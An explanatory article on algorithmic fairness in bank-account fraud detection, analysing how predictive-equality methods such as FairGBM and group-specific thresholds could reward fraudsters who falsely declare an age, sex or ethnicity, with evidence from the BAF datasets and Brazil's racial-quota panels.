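# Can fairness methods be exploited when fraudsters can fake their age, sex or ethnicity?

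## What does a fairness method change in a fraud detector?

Fraud detection uses statistical models to find dishonest applications, payments or claims among a much larger number of honest ones. Algorithmic fairness is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how a model's errors fall on different groups of people. A bank, insurer or public agency can apply this research by adjusting its detector so that it doesn't flag honest people of one age, sex or ethnicity more often than honest people of another. The characteristic that defines the groups is called the sensitive attribute. A fairness method is any change to the data, the training or the decision rule that evens out the errors across the groups.

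Most fairness methods assume that the recorded sensitive attribute is true. That assumption is unreliable in fraud detection, because someone who applies under a stolen or invented identity also chooses the age, sex and ethnicity that come with it. Spoofing means presenting a false value of the sensitive attribute by misreporting it, stealing an identity or making up a person. The declared group, which the system records, can then differ from the true group, which is that of the person behind the application. Whether spoofing helps a fraudster depends on what the fairness method changed and on whether the model uses the declared group in its decisions.

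### Scores, thresholds and errors

Online bank-account opening is a convenient case because researchers have published both data and fairness methods for it. *Turning the Tables* (Jesus, Pombal and colleagues, 2022) describes how the fraud works. The fraudster impersonates a real person or invents one, opens an account, and then either uses up its credit line or receives illicit payments through it. The bank cannot trace the culprit and bears the loss.

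The detector uses the application form and whatever the bank can derive from it, such as whether the phone number is valid or how many applications have come from the same postcode. It produces a risk score, which rises with the estimated chance of fraud. The detector flags applications that score above a threshold set by the bank, and here a flag means that the bank refuses the account. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest applicants the detector flags. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is the share of fraudulent applications it doesn't flag. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also turns away more honest applicants.

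Accuracy is not a useful measure here because only about 1% of applications are fraudulent, so a model that never flags anyone is right 99% of the time. Banks instead cap the false positive rate (FPR), the share of honest applicants wrongly flagged, at 5% in this case, and then look for the model that catches the most fraud under the cap. Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* that banks do this because wrongly refused customers may leave for good, and beyond some level those losses outweigh the fraud prevented. If 1,000 of 100,000 applications are fraudulent, a bank at the cap refuses 4,950 honest people. If the detector catches two thirds of the fraud, about as much as the better published models do, the bank turns away roughly seven honest applicants for every fraudster it stops.

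False positives harm those honest applicants. Jesus and colleagues note that access to a bank account is a basic right in the European Union, and that repeatedly denying credit to one group can widen gaps in wealth. Missed fraud costs the bank money. Jesus and colleagues treat the bank as the only party harmed by it, which leaves out the person whose identity the fraudster used.

### The Bank Account Fraud data

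Real fraud records are too sensitive to publish, so Jesus and colleagues released artificial ones, the Bank Account Fraud (BAF) datasets. They added noise to the anonymised records of a real consumer bank, trained a generative model on them, and sampled applications from it. Each of the six datasets has one million applications, with thirty features and eight months of activity. In the base version, 23% of applicants are over 50, and 1.8% of their applications are fraudulent, compared with 0.9% for younger applicants. The other five versions change the sizes of the groups, their fraud rates, or how easily a model can tell fraud from honest behaviour in each group.

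Jesus and colleagues then trained 100 models without any fairness method on the first six months and tested them on the last two at an overall FPR of 5%. Among the models that caught the most fraud, the younger group's FPR was only about 0.3 times the older group's, so honest over-50s were more than three times as likely to be refused. With the group sizes of the base version, that ratio implies an FPR of about 11% for the over-50s and a little over 3% for everyone else.

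The ages in these data are the ones applicants declared. A fraud rate of 1.8% "among over-50s" is a rate among applications that give an age over 50, and in the fraudulent ones that age belongs to the stolen or invented identity. Jesus and colleagues suspect that fraudsters prefer older identities because these get larger credit lines. Applicants filled in many of the fields themselves, and Jesus and colleagues write that they know of no solution to the resulting false entries.

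### Four meanings of "fair"

A threefold gap looks unfair to most people, but researchers have formally defined unfairness in several ways. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) describes demographic parity, criticises it, and proposes equalized odds and equal opportunity instead. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) defines predictive equality. In the formulas below, D = 1 means a flag, Y = 1 a fraudulent application and Y = 0 an honest one, and a and b are any two groups.

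| Criterion | Formula | Meaning in account opening |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | P(D=1 ∣ a) = P(D=1 ∣ b) | The same share of each group gets a flag |
| Predictive equality | P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=0, b) | Equal FPR: honest people face the same risk of refusal |
| Equal opportunity | P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=1, b) | Equal miss rate: the same share of fraud is caught |
| Equalized odds | P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, a) = P(D=1 ∣ Y=y, b) for y = 0 and y = 1 | Equal FPR and equal miss rate |

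Equal opportunity protects different people in fraud research than it did originally. Hardt and colleagues had loans and college admissions in mind, where Y = 1 marks deserving people, such as those who will repay, so the criterion protected them. Fraud researchers kept the formula, but in their data Y = 1 marks the fraudsters. In fraud detection, predictive equality is the criterion that protects people who deserve to pass. Jesus and colleagues and Pombal and colleagues both choose it because they see wrongful refusal as the harm to applicants.

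Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity mainly because it can rule out a perfect model. A perfect detector on the BAF data would fail demographic parity because it would flag 1.8% of the over-50s and 0.9% of the rest. For imperfect detectors, the objection has less force here than in lending because fraud is rare. A model that has an FPR of 5% in both groups and catches half the fraud in each would flag 5.8% of the older group and 5.4% of the younger. When 98 or 99 of every hundred applicants are honest, equal flag rates and equal FPRs are almost the same requirement.

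In the BAF example, predictive equality would move both groups' FPR to 5% if the overall FPR stayed at 5%. Per million applications, about 13,000 honest over-50s would pass instead of being refused. Because the overall FPR is fixed, about the same number of honest younger applicants would be refused instead of passing.

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, warn against using a group's false positive rate (FPR) to measure its welfare. The FPR is the share of a group's honest members who are wrongly flagged, so it falls when more low-risk honest people join the group, even though the model treats existing members no better. This can be a problem for a detector that relies on declared groups, because people can join a group by claiming to belong to it.

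### Why the definitions conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied the error rates together in one equation. It needs two more quantities: the prevalence p, which is the group's fraud rate, and the precision v, the share of flagged applications that really are fraudulent. Take a group of N applicants with miss rate m. The model catches Np(1 − m) frauds. If a share v of all flags is correct, then for each fraud caught there are (1 − v)/v honest people with a flag. Divide their number by the N(1 − p) honest applicants, and the result is

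FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m).

The equation holds for any classifier in any group, so if two groups differ in p, at least one of the other three quantities must also differ, unless the detector is perfect or catches nothing. Chouldechova's example was COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Its high-risk label was about equally precise for black and white defendants, but 51% of the black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white defendants, so the two groups' error rates could not match. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely to have received the high-risk label.

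In the BAF data, the equation's factor p/(1 − p) is about twice as large for over-50s as for other applicants. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, honest over-50s would face about twice the FPR of other honest applicants. Under the best ordinary models, they faced more than three times the FPR. The difference in fraud rates therefore explains much of the gap, but not all of it. The rest must come from less precise flags for older applicants, a lower miss rate among them, or both.

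Equalising error rates across groups with different fraud rates makes flags more reliable for one group than for another. With an FPR of 5% and half the fraud caught in each BAF group, a flag on an older applicant would be correct about 15% of the time and a flag on a younger one about 8%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with base rates of 50% in group A and 30% in group B. At a common threshold of 0.50, precision is similar (73.1% in A and 68.5% in B), but the FPR is 26.7% in A and 9.3% in B, and the miss rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering B's threshold to 0.30 brings both of its error rates close to A's, but by Chouldechova's equation the precision of flags in B then drops to about 54%. The FPRs converge only because more innocent members of B are flagged, since nothing changes for A.

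In that example, one adjustment happened to align both error rates. *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact* (2016) reports that constraining the FPR alone can widen the gap in miss rates. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) finds, on four standard datasets, that existing interventions shift unfairness from one measure to another without reducing the total. A bank that equalises only its FPR therefore doesn't control its miss rates, which matter to a fraudster because they are the chances of going undetected.

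Pombal and colleagues tested this on over 500,000 real applications to a large European bank, adding an artificial group label and controlling how it related to fraud. When one group had two or four times the fraud rate of the other, its honest members were wrongly flagged more often and its fraudsters were caught more often, whichever of the standard algorithms they used. When both groups had the same fraud rate but fraud was harder to recognise in one of them, that group's honest members were refused more often and its fraudsters also got through more often.

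### Three families of method

Researchers have proposed hundreds of fairness methods over fifteen years, according to *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025). They usually sort these methods by the stage at which they intervene, which is useful for studying spoofing because it shows when a method reads the sensitive attribute.

Pre-processing methods change the training data before a model is trained. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) lists the usual techniques as giving some records more weight, resampling so that groups are comparable, and re-encoding the features so that they reveal less about the protected attribute. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) found pre-processing methods in 37.9% of the software projects it examined, against 17.2% for adjustments made after training. They work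 with any learning algorithm but do not guarantee a fair model. In Pombal and colleagues' experiments, equalising the groups' fraud rates in the data balanced the errors when those rates were the only difference between the groups. It did not help when fraud in one group was harder to recognise, and hiding the group label from the model widened the gap in false positive rates.

Reweighting and resampling need the attribute only during training. A false group label can therefore distort the model, but a new applicant's declared age has no effect through the method itself. Some other pre-processing methods also need the attribute when scoring new applicants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a technique that converts scores into percentiles within each group, so that a person riskier than 90% of one group receives the same value as a person riskier than 90% of another. The system uses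 the group a new applicant declares to convert their score.

**Constraining the training.** In-processing methods leave the data unchanged and alter the learning algorithm's objective. The closest example to the present case is FairGBM, which Cruz, Belém and colleagues (*FairGBM*, 2022) built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. Feedzai researchers also produced the BAF data and Pombal and colleagues' experiments, so much of the evidence on fairness in account opening comes from one firm. FairGBM extends gradient boosting, which builds a model as a sum of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it.

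The constraint allows the groups' FPRs to differ by no more than a small tolerance. Each group's constraint has a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, which determines how heavily a violation counts. Training is then a game with two players. The model player changes the scores to reduce the prediction error plus the weighted violations, and the constraint player changes the weights to increase that same total. The FPR depends on how many honest applicants score above a threshold, so a slight change in one score usually leaves it unchanged, and the algorithm has no slope to follow. Cruz and colleagues therefore give the model player a smooth substitute, in which each honest applicant contributes log(1 + e^f), where f is the applicant's score in log-odds. This contribution rises steadily with the score. The constraint player keeps using the true FPR.

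1. Give every application the same constant score, and set all the weights to zero.
2. For each training record, work out how a small change in its score would affect the prediction error plus the weighted gaps in the substitute rate.
3. Measure the actual gaps in FPR between the groups.
4. Fit a small tree that moves the scores in the direction that lowers the model player's total, and add a fraction of it to the model.
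5. Raise each weight in proportion to the corresponding gap in FPR, then return to step 2 until the model has its planned number of trees.

The weights start at zero, so the first tree is ordinary. As they grow, the extra term lowers the scores of honest applicants in the group with the highest substitute rate and raises those of honest applicants in the other group. To respect the bank's cap, Cruz and colleagues also constrain the overall FPR to at most 5%. They need this constraint because the method makes the groups equal at only one threshold, and a bank that moves the threshold afterwards will probably lose that equality.

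Cruz and colleagues tested FairGBM on real account-opening data, comparing applicants under 50 with those 50 or over. When they selected models mainly for fraud caught, ordinary boosting caught 67.3% of the fraud, and the ratio between the groups' false positive rates was 0.36, where 1 means equal rates. FairGBM raised the ratio to 0.80 while catching 66.6% of the fraud, a loss of less than one percentage point. A competing method, which searches over a grid of constraint weights, reached 0.98 but caught only about 24% of the fraud.

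FairGBM uses the recorded group of every training record, but the finished model uses an applicant's age only if the bank keeps age among the inputs. A model that uses the attribute when it makes a decision is group-aware, and one that does not is group-blind, even if the attribute was used in training. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) show that group-blind models can still treat groups differently through other features that correlate with the attribute.

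**Setting thresholds by group.** Post-processing methods change only how a finished model's scores become decisions. Hardt and colleagues propose flagging an applicant whose score exceeds the threshold for that applicant's group. For predictive equality, the bank uses past data to find the score that 5% of honest over-50s exceed and the score that 5% of honest younger people exceed, and sets these as the two groups' thresholds. Equalized odds is harder because one threshold per group may not match both error rates across groups. In that case, Hardt and colleagues have the system choose at random between two thresholds for some applicants.

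This family must read the declared group at every decision, and it has the strongest theoretical support of the three. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that the rule with the greatest net benefit under predictive equality uses a separate risk threshold for each group, whereas the best rule without a fairness requirement uses a single threshold for everyone. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) extends the result to a wide class of fairness measures and to all three families. It shows that the best attainable compromises between fairness and performance always amount to group-specific thresholds, whatever the method. In one of its examples, a constrained training method produced such thresholds without access to the attribute.

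Experiments on other tasks support this. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models on American census and medical-survey data. Group thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat every method they tested, including Cruz's own FairGBM. But they measured accuracy and equalized odds on tasks such as predicting income, not fraud caught under a 5% cap, so a bank could reasonably still prefer FairGBM. None of these comparisons tested what happens when applicants lie about their group, and that possibility is another reason to look beyond accuracy.

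### Where an attacker can get in

The most direct entry point is the decision. If the system reads the declared group, a fraudster can change it and leave the rest of the scheme as it was. The spoofing gain is the resulting rise in the chance of passing:

spoofing gain = P(pass ∣ declared group b, same scheme) − P(pass ∣ declared group a, same scheme).

Fraudsters can gain from faking their age even when a detector uses no fairness method. If an ordinary model uses age and scores older applicants as riskier, a fraudster can get a lower risk score by claiming to be young. A fairness method that lowers the flag rate of older applicants may shrink that advantage, cancel it, or reverse it so that claiming to be older helps.

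Attackers can also change the model more slowly through data poisoning, which means corrupting the data it learns from. In account opening, the bank labels each application after a few months of account activity, and it never learns whether the applications it refused were fraudulent. Predictive equality depends on the FPR, which counts only applications labelled legitimate. To influence the fairness constraint, an attacker therefore needs false identities that behave well enough to pass for genuine customers. Frauds that the bank later uncovers still affect the model, but through the ordinary prediction error.

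The third entry point is knowledge of the fairness rule. An attacker who knows the rule doesn't have to guess which group to declare, although this knowledge doesn't itself change an application or a training record. A bank may disclose its fairness criterion to a regulator or to the public, and a fraudster with many identities can also learn something about the thresholds by submitting applications.

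Ordinary applicants may also misstate their age, even if they mean to use the account lawfully. Strategic classification, the study of models whose subjects spend effort or money altering their data to get a better decision, often deals with people like this, who have one real identity, can change a few details and have something to lose if the bank finds out. A fraudster who works with stolen or invented identities can choose every detail, submit many versions and abandon the ones that fail. The ordinary applicant's lie adds a legitimate customer to the wrong group's false positive rate, while the fraudster's lie adds a case to the wrong group's miss rate once the bank discovers the fraud.

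## Can applicants fake the attribute, and do they?

Applicants can exploit a fairness method with a false age, sex or ethnicity only if it gets into the record, and how easily that happens depends on who fills in the record. Usually the applicant does, under a real, stolen or invented name. Sometimes the institution doesn't ask and instead guesses the attribute from a name, an address or a photograph.

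| How the false group arises | What the liar must control | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Misreported field: a real applicant gives the wrong age, sex or ethnicity | One entry on the form | Comparison with a document or register that records the attribute |
| Stolen identity: the applicant poses as a real person | Enough of that person's details to pass as them | Evidence that the applicant is the person named |
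| Invented person | A whole set of details that fit together | A search of the registers and credit histories where a real person would appear |
| Guessed attribute | Whatever the institution bases its guess on | Comparison of the guess with a document or the person's own answer |

Stolen identities are the hardest of these for a bank to detect. If a fraudster applies as a real woman of 63, the date of birth on the form is hers and will match any register the bank consults. The declared group is false only because someone else is applying, so verifying the date of birth doesn't tell the bank how old the actual applicant is. An invented person has no true record to match, so the fraudster can pick any age but has to make the rest of the file fit it.

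How easily applicants can fake an attribute also depends on which attribute it is. Identity documents show a date of birth and often a sex, so a bank that asks for one can catch a simple misreport of either. Few documents record ethnicity, so the applicant's own word is often the only evidence.

When an institution guesses the attribute, the record can be wrong even if nobody lied. Sant'Anna, Sardoschau and Schmeißer (2026), in *Perceptions of Race in the Labor Market*, assembled three measures of race for 330,000 Brazilian workers: the employer's classification, the worker's own, and the skin tone an algorithm read from photographs. They treat the employer's entry as a perception, which may differ from how workers describe themselves. Guessing also fails to stop a fraudster who uses a stolen identity, because a guess based on the stolen name and address describes the victim.

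Some false entries are mistakes by legitimate applicants, and others are lies by fraudsters. Jesus and colleagues know of no solution for either.

### Older identities in account-opening fraud

The direct evidence on banks comes from Feedzai, the fraud-detection company behind the BAF data. Jesus and colleagues suspect that fraudsters tend to impersonate older people to get their larger credit lines, and Pombal and colleagues state this as fact. The two papers share several authors, so both probably draw on the same experience at Feedzai, and both mention the pattern only in passing.

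In the base BAF data, over-50s have twice the fraud rate of everyone else, but most fraudsters still present themselves as 50 or younger. About 4,100 fraudulent applications per million use an identity over 50, and about 6,900 use a younger one. Older identities therefore appear in 37% of the fraud, compared with 23% of all applications. The approximate figures that Jesus and colleagues give for the bank's original records imply that older identities appear in about a third of the fraud.

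Fraudsters might not prefer older identities. Honest people who open accounts online tend to be younger than the adult population, so a thief who took identities at random from all adults would end up with an older mix. In much of Europe, well over 37% of adults are past 50. Random theft there could produce as many older identities as the BAF data contain, or more, even if thieves ignored credit lines. The credit explanation is plausible and comes from people who work on the problem, but the doubled fraud rate alone doesn't establish it.

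Under either explanation, the doubled fraud rate doesn't show how older people behave. It shows that applications giving an older age are riskier, which is different from the claim a bank might use to defend the threefold gap in false positive rates, that older applicants are riskier. The bank is refusing honest over-50s because fraudsters use ages like theirs.

If the credit explanation is right, the motive has nothing to do with fairness. A fraudster who wants to drain a credit line cares about the chance of passing, q, and also about the size of the line, L, and will prefer an older identity whenever

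q(older) × L(older) > q(younger) × L(younger).

Suppose the detector passes 30% of frauds that use an older identity and 40% of those that use a younger one. The spoofing gain from claiming to be older is then minus ten percentage points, but the older identity pays more on average if its credit line is more than a third larger. A bank may therefore see many older identities among its frauds even though its detector catches a larger share of them. Fraudsters who only want an account to receive illicit payments don't benefit from a larger credit line, so they don't have this reason to accept the lower odds.

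Switching identity can also change which features reveal the fraud. Pombal and colleagues give the example of fraudsters who impersonate older people but sign up with fake e-mail addresses. A feature that estimates how likely an address is to be fake would then separate fraud from legitimate applications better among applicants who report an older age. The spoofing gain assumes that the rest of the scheme stays the same, which may not be true in practice.

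None of this is a documented case of fraudsters exploiting a fairness method. Fraudsters do adapt to detectors in general, and Pombal and colleagues expect their behaviour to shift as they learn to fool the model in use. But to show that fraudsters had exploited a fairness method, a bank would need evidence that the ages declared in fraudulent applications moved towards the favoured group after it adopted the method, and that credit limits had not changed over the same period. Cruz and colleagues' account-opening test of FairGBM, the fairness-constrained training method, can't supply that evidence because it used past applications, whose senders had no chance to react to the new model.

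### False claims under Brazil's racial quotas

Programmes run by people are better evidence of what happens when membership of a group brings a known benefit. Brazil's 2012 quota law requires federal universities to reserve at least half their places for students from public schools. Within that half, it sets aside places for black (*preto*), brown (*pardo*) and indigenous students in proportion to their share of the state's population. Because each type of place has its own cut-off mark, an applicant who falls short in the general competition may still get in through a reserved place.

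At first, candidates for racial quotas at Brazilian universities only had to sign a declaration of their race. *Comissões de Heteroidentificação Étnico-Racial* (Santos, 2021) reports that universities checked almost no declarations between 2013 and 2016, and that the law set no penalty for a false one. Black students' groups and the wider Black movement then reported white students in reserved places, and federal prosecutors pressed universities to act. Universities set up some panels to investigate enrolled students after a complaint and others to examine every quota candidate before enrolment. *Mapa das Comissões de Heteroidentificação Étnico-Racial das Universidades Federais Brasileiras* (Santos, 2021) identified 94 panels by late 2020 through a freedom-of-information survey. All but one reported judging candidates in person and solely by their appearance.

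Santos collected results from several universities, and Santos and Silva, in *Efeitos da Banca de Heteroidentificação Racial na Trajetória Acadêmica dos Alunos*, report those for Minas Gerais. Four universities have full counts:

| Federal university | Candidates called | Did not attend | Attended | Rejected (share of those attending) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recôncavo da Bahia, 2017–2019 | 3,894 | 2,347 | 1,547 | 102 (7%) |
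| Rio Grande do Sul, 2018 | 1,330 | 285 | 1,045 | 357 (34%) |
| Uberlândia, 2017 | 1,093 | 371 | 722 | 326 (45%) |
| Minas Gerais, first year of the panel | 1,850 | 753 | 1,097 | 523 (48%) |

These numbers are large, but they don't show what share of candidates lied. At Recôncavo da Bahia the panel rejected under 3% of the candidates it called. If everyone who stayed away had made a false claim, the figure would be 63%. Santos takes the absences as a sign that the panels scare off people who expect rejection. But some of the absent candidates may have found a place elsewhere, and others may have had a good claim but not wanted to defend it before a panel.

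A rejection also doesn't prove that the candidate lied. *Seeing Race Like a State* (Moraes Silva, Toste Daflon and Giraut, 2023) examines the panels of 35 federal institutions and describes light-skinned *pardos* as the collateral damage of the system. In a 2019 household survey, 47% of Brazilians called themselves *pardo*, a category with no clear boundary. What candidates say can matter as well as how they look. In one early case, a panel accepted a blonde, light-skinned woman who explained that she had had to straighten her hair to get a sales job.

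Appeals give some indication of how much a rejection depends on the panel. At Rio Grande do Sul, the appeals board granted 52 of 451 appeals, including some from people who had missed the first hearing. At the Fluminense federal university in Rio de Janeiro state, 86 of 113 rejected candidates appealed. The university sent them to a new panel that included opponents of the appearance test and also considered ancestry. That panel upheld only 38 of the rejections, so more than half of the supposed false claims in that group were accepted once the criterion and the judges changed. Santos regards this as sabotage of the first panel. That may be fair, but the reversals also show that an outsider can infer little from a rejection.

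Some disputes have reached the press and the courts. The Brazilian Report describes an 18-year-old who had always identified as multiracial and lost a place to study medicine at the University of São Paulo, a state university, when its committee disagreed. In a ruling published by ConJur, a legal news site, a federal court held that the 2022 panel rules at Minas Gerais were invalid because they excluded documents and ancestry and left the decision to the examiners' subjective judgement.

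Studies that don't rely on panels give better evidence that the benefit itself changes what people declare. Moraes Silva and colleagues cite a survey experiment in which about half of the *pardo* respondents chose *negro* when the only alternative was white. The share rose significantly when the questionnaire mentioned racial quotas at the start, even though no answer could gain anyone a university place. Francis-Tan and Tannuri-Pianto, in *Inside the black box* (2015), surveyed people who had entered the University of Brasília before and after it reserved 20% of its places for black applicants. They found a shift from non-black to black identification that persisted after college. People who had lied only to get in would have had little reason to keep lying after college, so at least some of them had probably come to see themselves differently.

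Declarations shifted again when universities introduced the panels. Santos and Silva report that at Minas Gerais the share of new students who declared themselves black or brown fell from 48.8% to 44.7% in the panel's first year, with the sharper fall among *pardos*. At Viçosa, the university they studied themselves, the *pardo* share fell from 38.0% to 33.5% while the *preto* share rose from 10.6% to 13.4%. At Rio Grande do Sul the number of candidates classified for places reserved for black applicants dropped from 1,117 to 436 in a year. Santos interprets that drop as prevented fraud. Batista and Figueiredo, in *Comissões de Heteroidentificação Racial para Acesso em Universidades Federais*, conclude that the panel has significantly reduced the access of self-declared black people. We can't tell from the count alone which interpretation is right, because it falls both when panels deter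 liars and when they discourage genuine *pardos*.

The deterrent effect is not uniform. O Popular reported that the federal university of Goiás rejected 275 of 2,099 declarations in 2018 (13%) and 420 of 2,264 in 2019 (19%). These figures include candidates who failed to produce documents, and the panel may have become stricter, but the rate would probably have fallen if the panel's first year had deterred most false claimants.

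How an institution looks for false claims also affects how many it finds. Viçosa received 51 complaints in 2017 and cancelled 21 enrolments. Panels that see every candidate reject hundreds of people, but they need more staff and require honest applicants to attend hearings too. For the recent national civil-service exam, 415,000 people registered under the racial quotas and about 46,000 reached the panel stage. Brasil de Fato reports that this took 637 panels and 3,257 assessors, and that public defenders were still asking how many candidates had failed.

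The quotas are strong evidence that people change the group they declare when they know it helps and nobody checks, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many bank fraudsters would do the same. A quota is public and the reward is a university degree, while a fairness method only modestly improves a fraudster's odds of passing, and the fraudster may not know about it. Quota candidates also have only one identity to present, whereas a fraudster may have many stolen ones.

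### Remote checks and generated images

Brazil's panels have an advantage over online banks because they meet candidates in person. Moraes Silva and colleagues note that interviews avoid the problem of manipulated photographs, and 31 of the 35 institutions they studied relied on interviews by 2020. A bank that opens accounts online usually works from uploaded images or a video call.

Generative AI weakens that kind of evidence. Image generators can produce a convincing face that belongs to nobody, or a picture of a document that no authority issued, with little effort or skill. This matters most for stolen and invented identities, where the bank's best defence is to link the applicant to the identity, often with a picture. It matters much less for a misreported date of birth, which a bank can check in a government register without relying on an image. But where an institution guesses the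 attribute from a photograph, an applicant can choose which group they appear to belong to by submitting a generated face.

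## When does a separate threshold for each group reward a lie?

A false age helps a fraudster only if the detector is more lenient towards that age. For a fraudster, passing means that the detector misses the fraud, so the spoofing gain from claiming to be older is the difference between two miss rates for the same scheme:

spoofing gain = miss rate with an older declared age − miss rate with a younger declared age.

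Predictive equality instead constrains the false positive rate (FPR) of honest applicants. Setting thresholds that give two age groups the same FPR may or may not give fraudsters a reason to lie about their age, depending on why the FPRs differed before.

### One gap, two possible causes

This example uses made-up scores that roughly reproduce the FPRs in the BAF data. Suppose the risk scores of honest younger applicants follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores of honest older applicants have the same spread but a mean of 0.61. A bank that flags every score above 1.85 refuses 3.2% of the honest younger applicants and 10.7% of the honest older ones. If 23% of applicants are in the older group, the overall FPR is just under the 5% cap.

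To reach predictive equality at 5%, the bank sets each group's threshold at the score that 5% of its honest members exceed, which is 1.645 for younger applicants and 2.255 for older ones. Compared with the single threshold, this is slightly stricter for younger applicants and much more lenient for older ones.

The example also includes fraudsters, whose scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 when they declare a younger age. Their scores when they declare an older age depend on where the 0.61 comes from.

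In Case A, the model itself adds 0.61 to the score of anyone who declares an older age. Otherwise, it scores honest people of different ages alike. A fraudster who switches to an older identity gets the same addition, so the mean score rises to 2.61.

In Case B, the model ignores the declared age. Honest older people score higher because of other details in their applications, such as a recently created e-mail address. A fraudster who changes only the age keeps the same score.

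The table gives the miss rate, which is the share of frauds that the detector misses. It equals Φ(threshold − mean fraud score), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

| Case | Thresholds | Missed as younger | Missed as older | Gain from claiming to be older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the model penalises an older age | 1.85 for everyone | Φ(−0.15) = 44% | Φ(−0.76) = 22% | −22 points |
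| A: the model penalises an older age | 1.645 and 2.255 | Φ(−0.355) = 36% | Φ(−0.355) = 36% | 0 |
| B: the model ignores age | 1.85 for everyone | Φ(−0.15) = 44% | Φ(−0.15) = 44% | 0 |
| B: the model ignores age | 1.645 and 2.255 | Φ(−0.355) = 36% | Φ(0.255) = 60% | +24 points |

Under the ordinary model in Case A, a fraudster could double the chance of passing by claiming to be young. Separate thresholds remove that advantage, because the older group's extra leeway exactly cancels the penalty for declaring an older age. In Case B, nobody had a reason to lie about age until the bank introduced separate thresholds. Now a fraud that scores between 1.645 and 2.255, as about 24% do, fails with a younger identity and passes with an older one.

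A fraudster who can claim any identity and knows how often fraud is missed in each group will choose the one with the higher miss rate. Before the change, that gave a 44% chance of passing in both cases. Afterwards, the chance falls to 36% in Case A and rises to 60% in Case B, even though both banks use the same fairness method and thresholds, with the same effect on honest applicants.

The size of the gain also depends on how convincing the frauds are. The gain of 24 percentage points is about the largest possible with thresholds 0.61 apart and scores this spread out, because the frauds' mean score of 2 is almost midway between the thresholds. Cruder frauds with a mean score of 4 would pass 1% of the time as younger applicants and 4% as older ones, so claiming to be older would raise their pass rate by only three points.

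### The general rule

The sign of the gain doesn't depend on the bell curves. Let k be the age penalty, which is the amount the score rises when an applicant changes the declared age from younger to older and leaves everything else alone. Let F(s) be the share of frauds that score below s when they declare a younger age. Then

spoofing gain = F(older threshold − k) − F(younger threshold).

F rises with the score, so the gain is positive when the older threshold exceeds the younger one by more than k. Claiming to be older therefore helps when the higher threshold for older applicants more than offsets the model's penalty for their age.

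Predictive equality determines how much leeway they get. If the honest scores of the two groups have the same shape, the thresholds must differ by the whole gap between the groups, which is k + r. Here r is the part of the gap that comes from everything other than the declared age. The penalty k then cancels, leaving

spoofing gain under predictive equality = F(younger threshold + r) − F(younger threshold).

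With a single threshold t for everyone, the gain was F(t − k) − F(t), which depends only on k. So in an ordinary model, the gain or loss from a false age depends on how the model uses age itself, while in a model with equalised FPRs it depends on how honest people of different ages differ in other respects. In Case A r is zero, and in Case B k is zero.

Honest older people can also have more false positives because the model is less certain about them, even if their average score is no higher. Suppose their scores average 0, like everyone else's, but have a standard deviation of 1.49 because the bank has less useful information about older customers. A threshold of 1.85 again refuses 10.7% of them. To bring that down to 5%, the bank has to raise their threshold to about 2.45. If the model ignores declared age, fraudsters with older identities then pass 67% of the time. Poor data on a group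 can therefore make that group more attractive to impersonate than a difference in average scores would.

The age penalty may also vary between schemes, as the fake e-mail addresses in Pombal and colleagues' example suggest. A model built from decision trees can learn that a suspicious address is a stronger sign of fraud when the applicant gives an older age. Schemes with fake addresses then face a large age penalty, and schemes with good addresses a small one. With the same pair of thresholds, claiming an older age can therefore help some frauds and hurt others, which an average gain of zero would hide.

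The bank can create the same reward with one threshold for everyone. If it leaves age among the inputs, a fairness-constrained training method such as FairGBM can learn to lower the scores of older applicants directly. That amounts to a negative age penalty, so the formula gives a positive gain from claiming to be older.

Some theoretical work assumes Case B. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) studies invented populations of applicants who change their features at a cost. It scores applicants on those features and represents group fairness as a strict threshold for the advantaged group and a lenient one for the disadvantaged group. An advantaged applicant who could switch groups without changing any features would gain the whole difference between the thresholds.

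### Telling the cases apart

A bank can't tell from its FPRs which case it is in, because they start at about 3% and 11% in both cases. Miss rates are more informative. In Case A, the ordinary model misses half as many frauds with older identities as with younger ones, while in Case B it misses the same share of each.

Pombal and colleagues produced patterns like these in experiments with artificial group labels. When one group had more fraud, it had a higher FPR and a lower miss rate, and removing the label from the model's inputs balanced the errors. We would expect this if the model was penalising the label itself, as in Case A. When fraud was instead harder to recognise in one group, both of that group's error rates were higher, and removing the label didn't help. This looks more like Case B, but the resemblance is loose because the frauds in the two groups also had different features.

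Those different features are a problem for any diagnosis based on error rates. If fraudsters with older identities run cruder schemes, the model will catch more of them even if it ignores age, and the bank may wrongly conclude that the model penalizes age. Hardt and colleagues call a test "oblivious" if it uses only people's groups, their outcomes and the model's predictions. They proved that such tests cannot distinguish some situations that have quite different causes but produce the same statistics. A bank has even less information, since it doesn't learn the outcomes of the applications it refuses.

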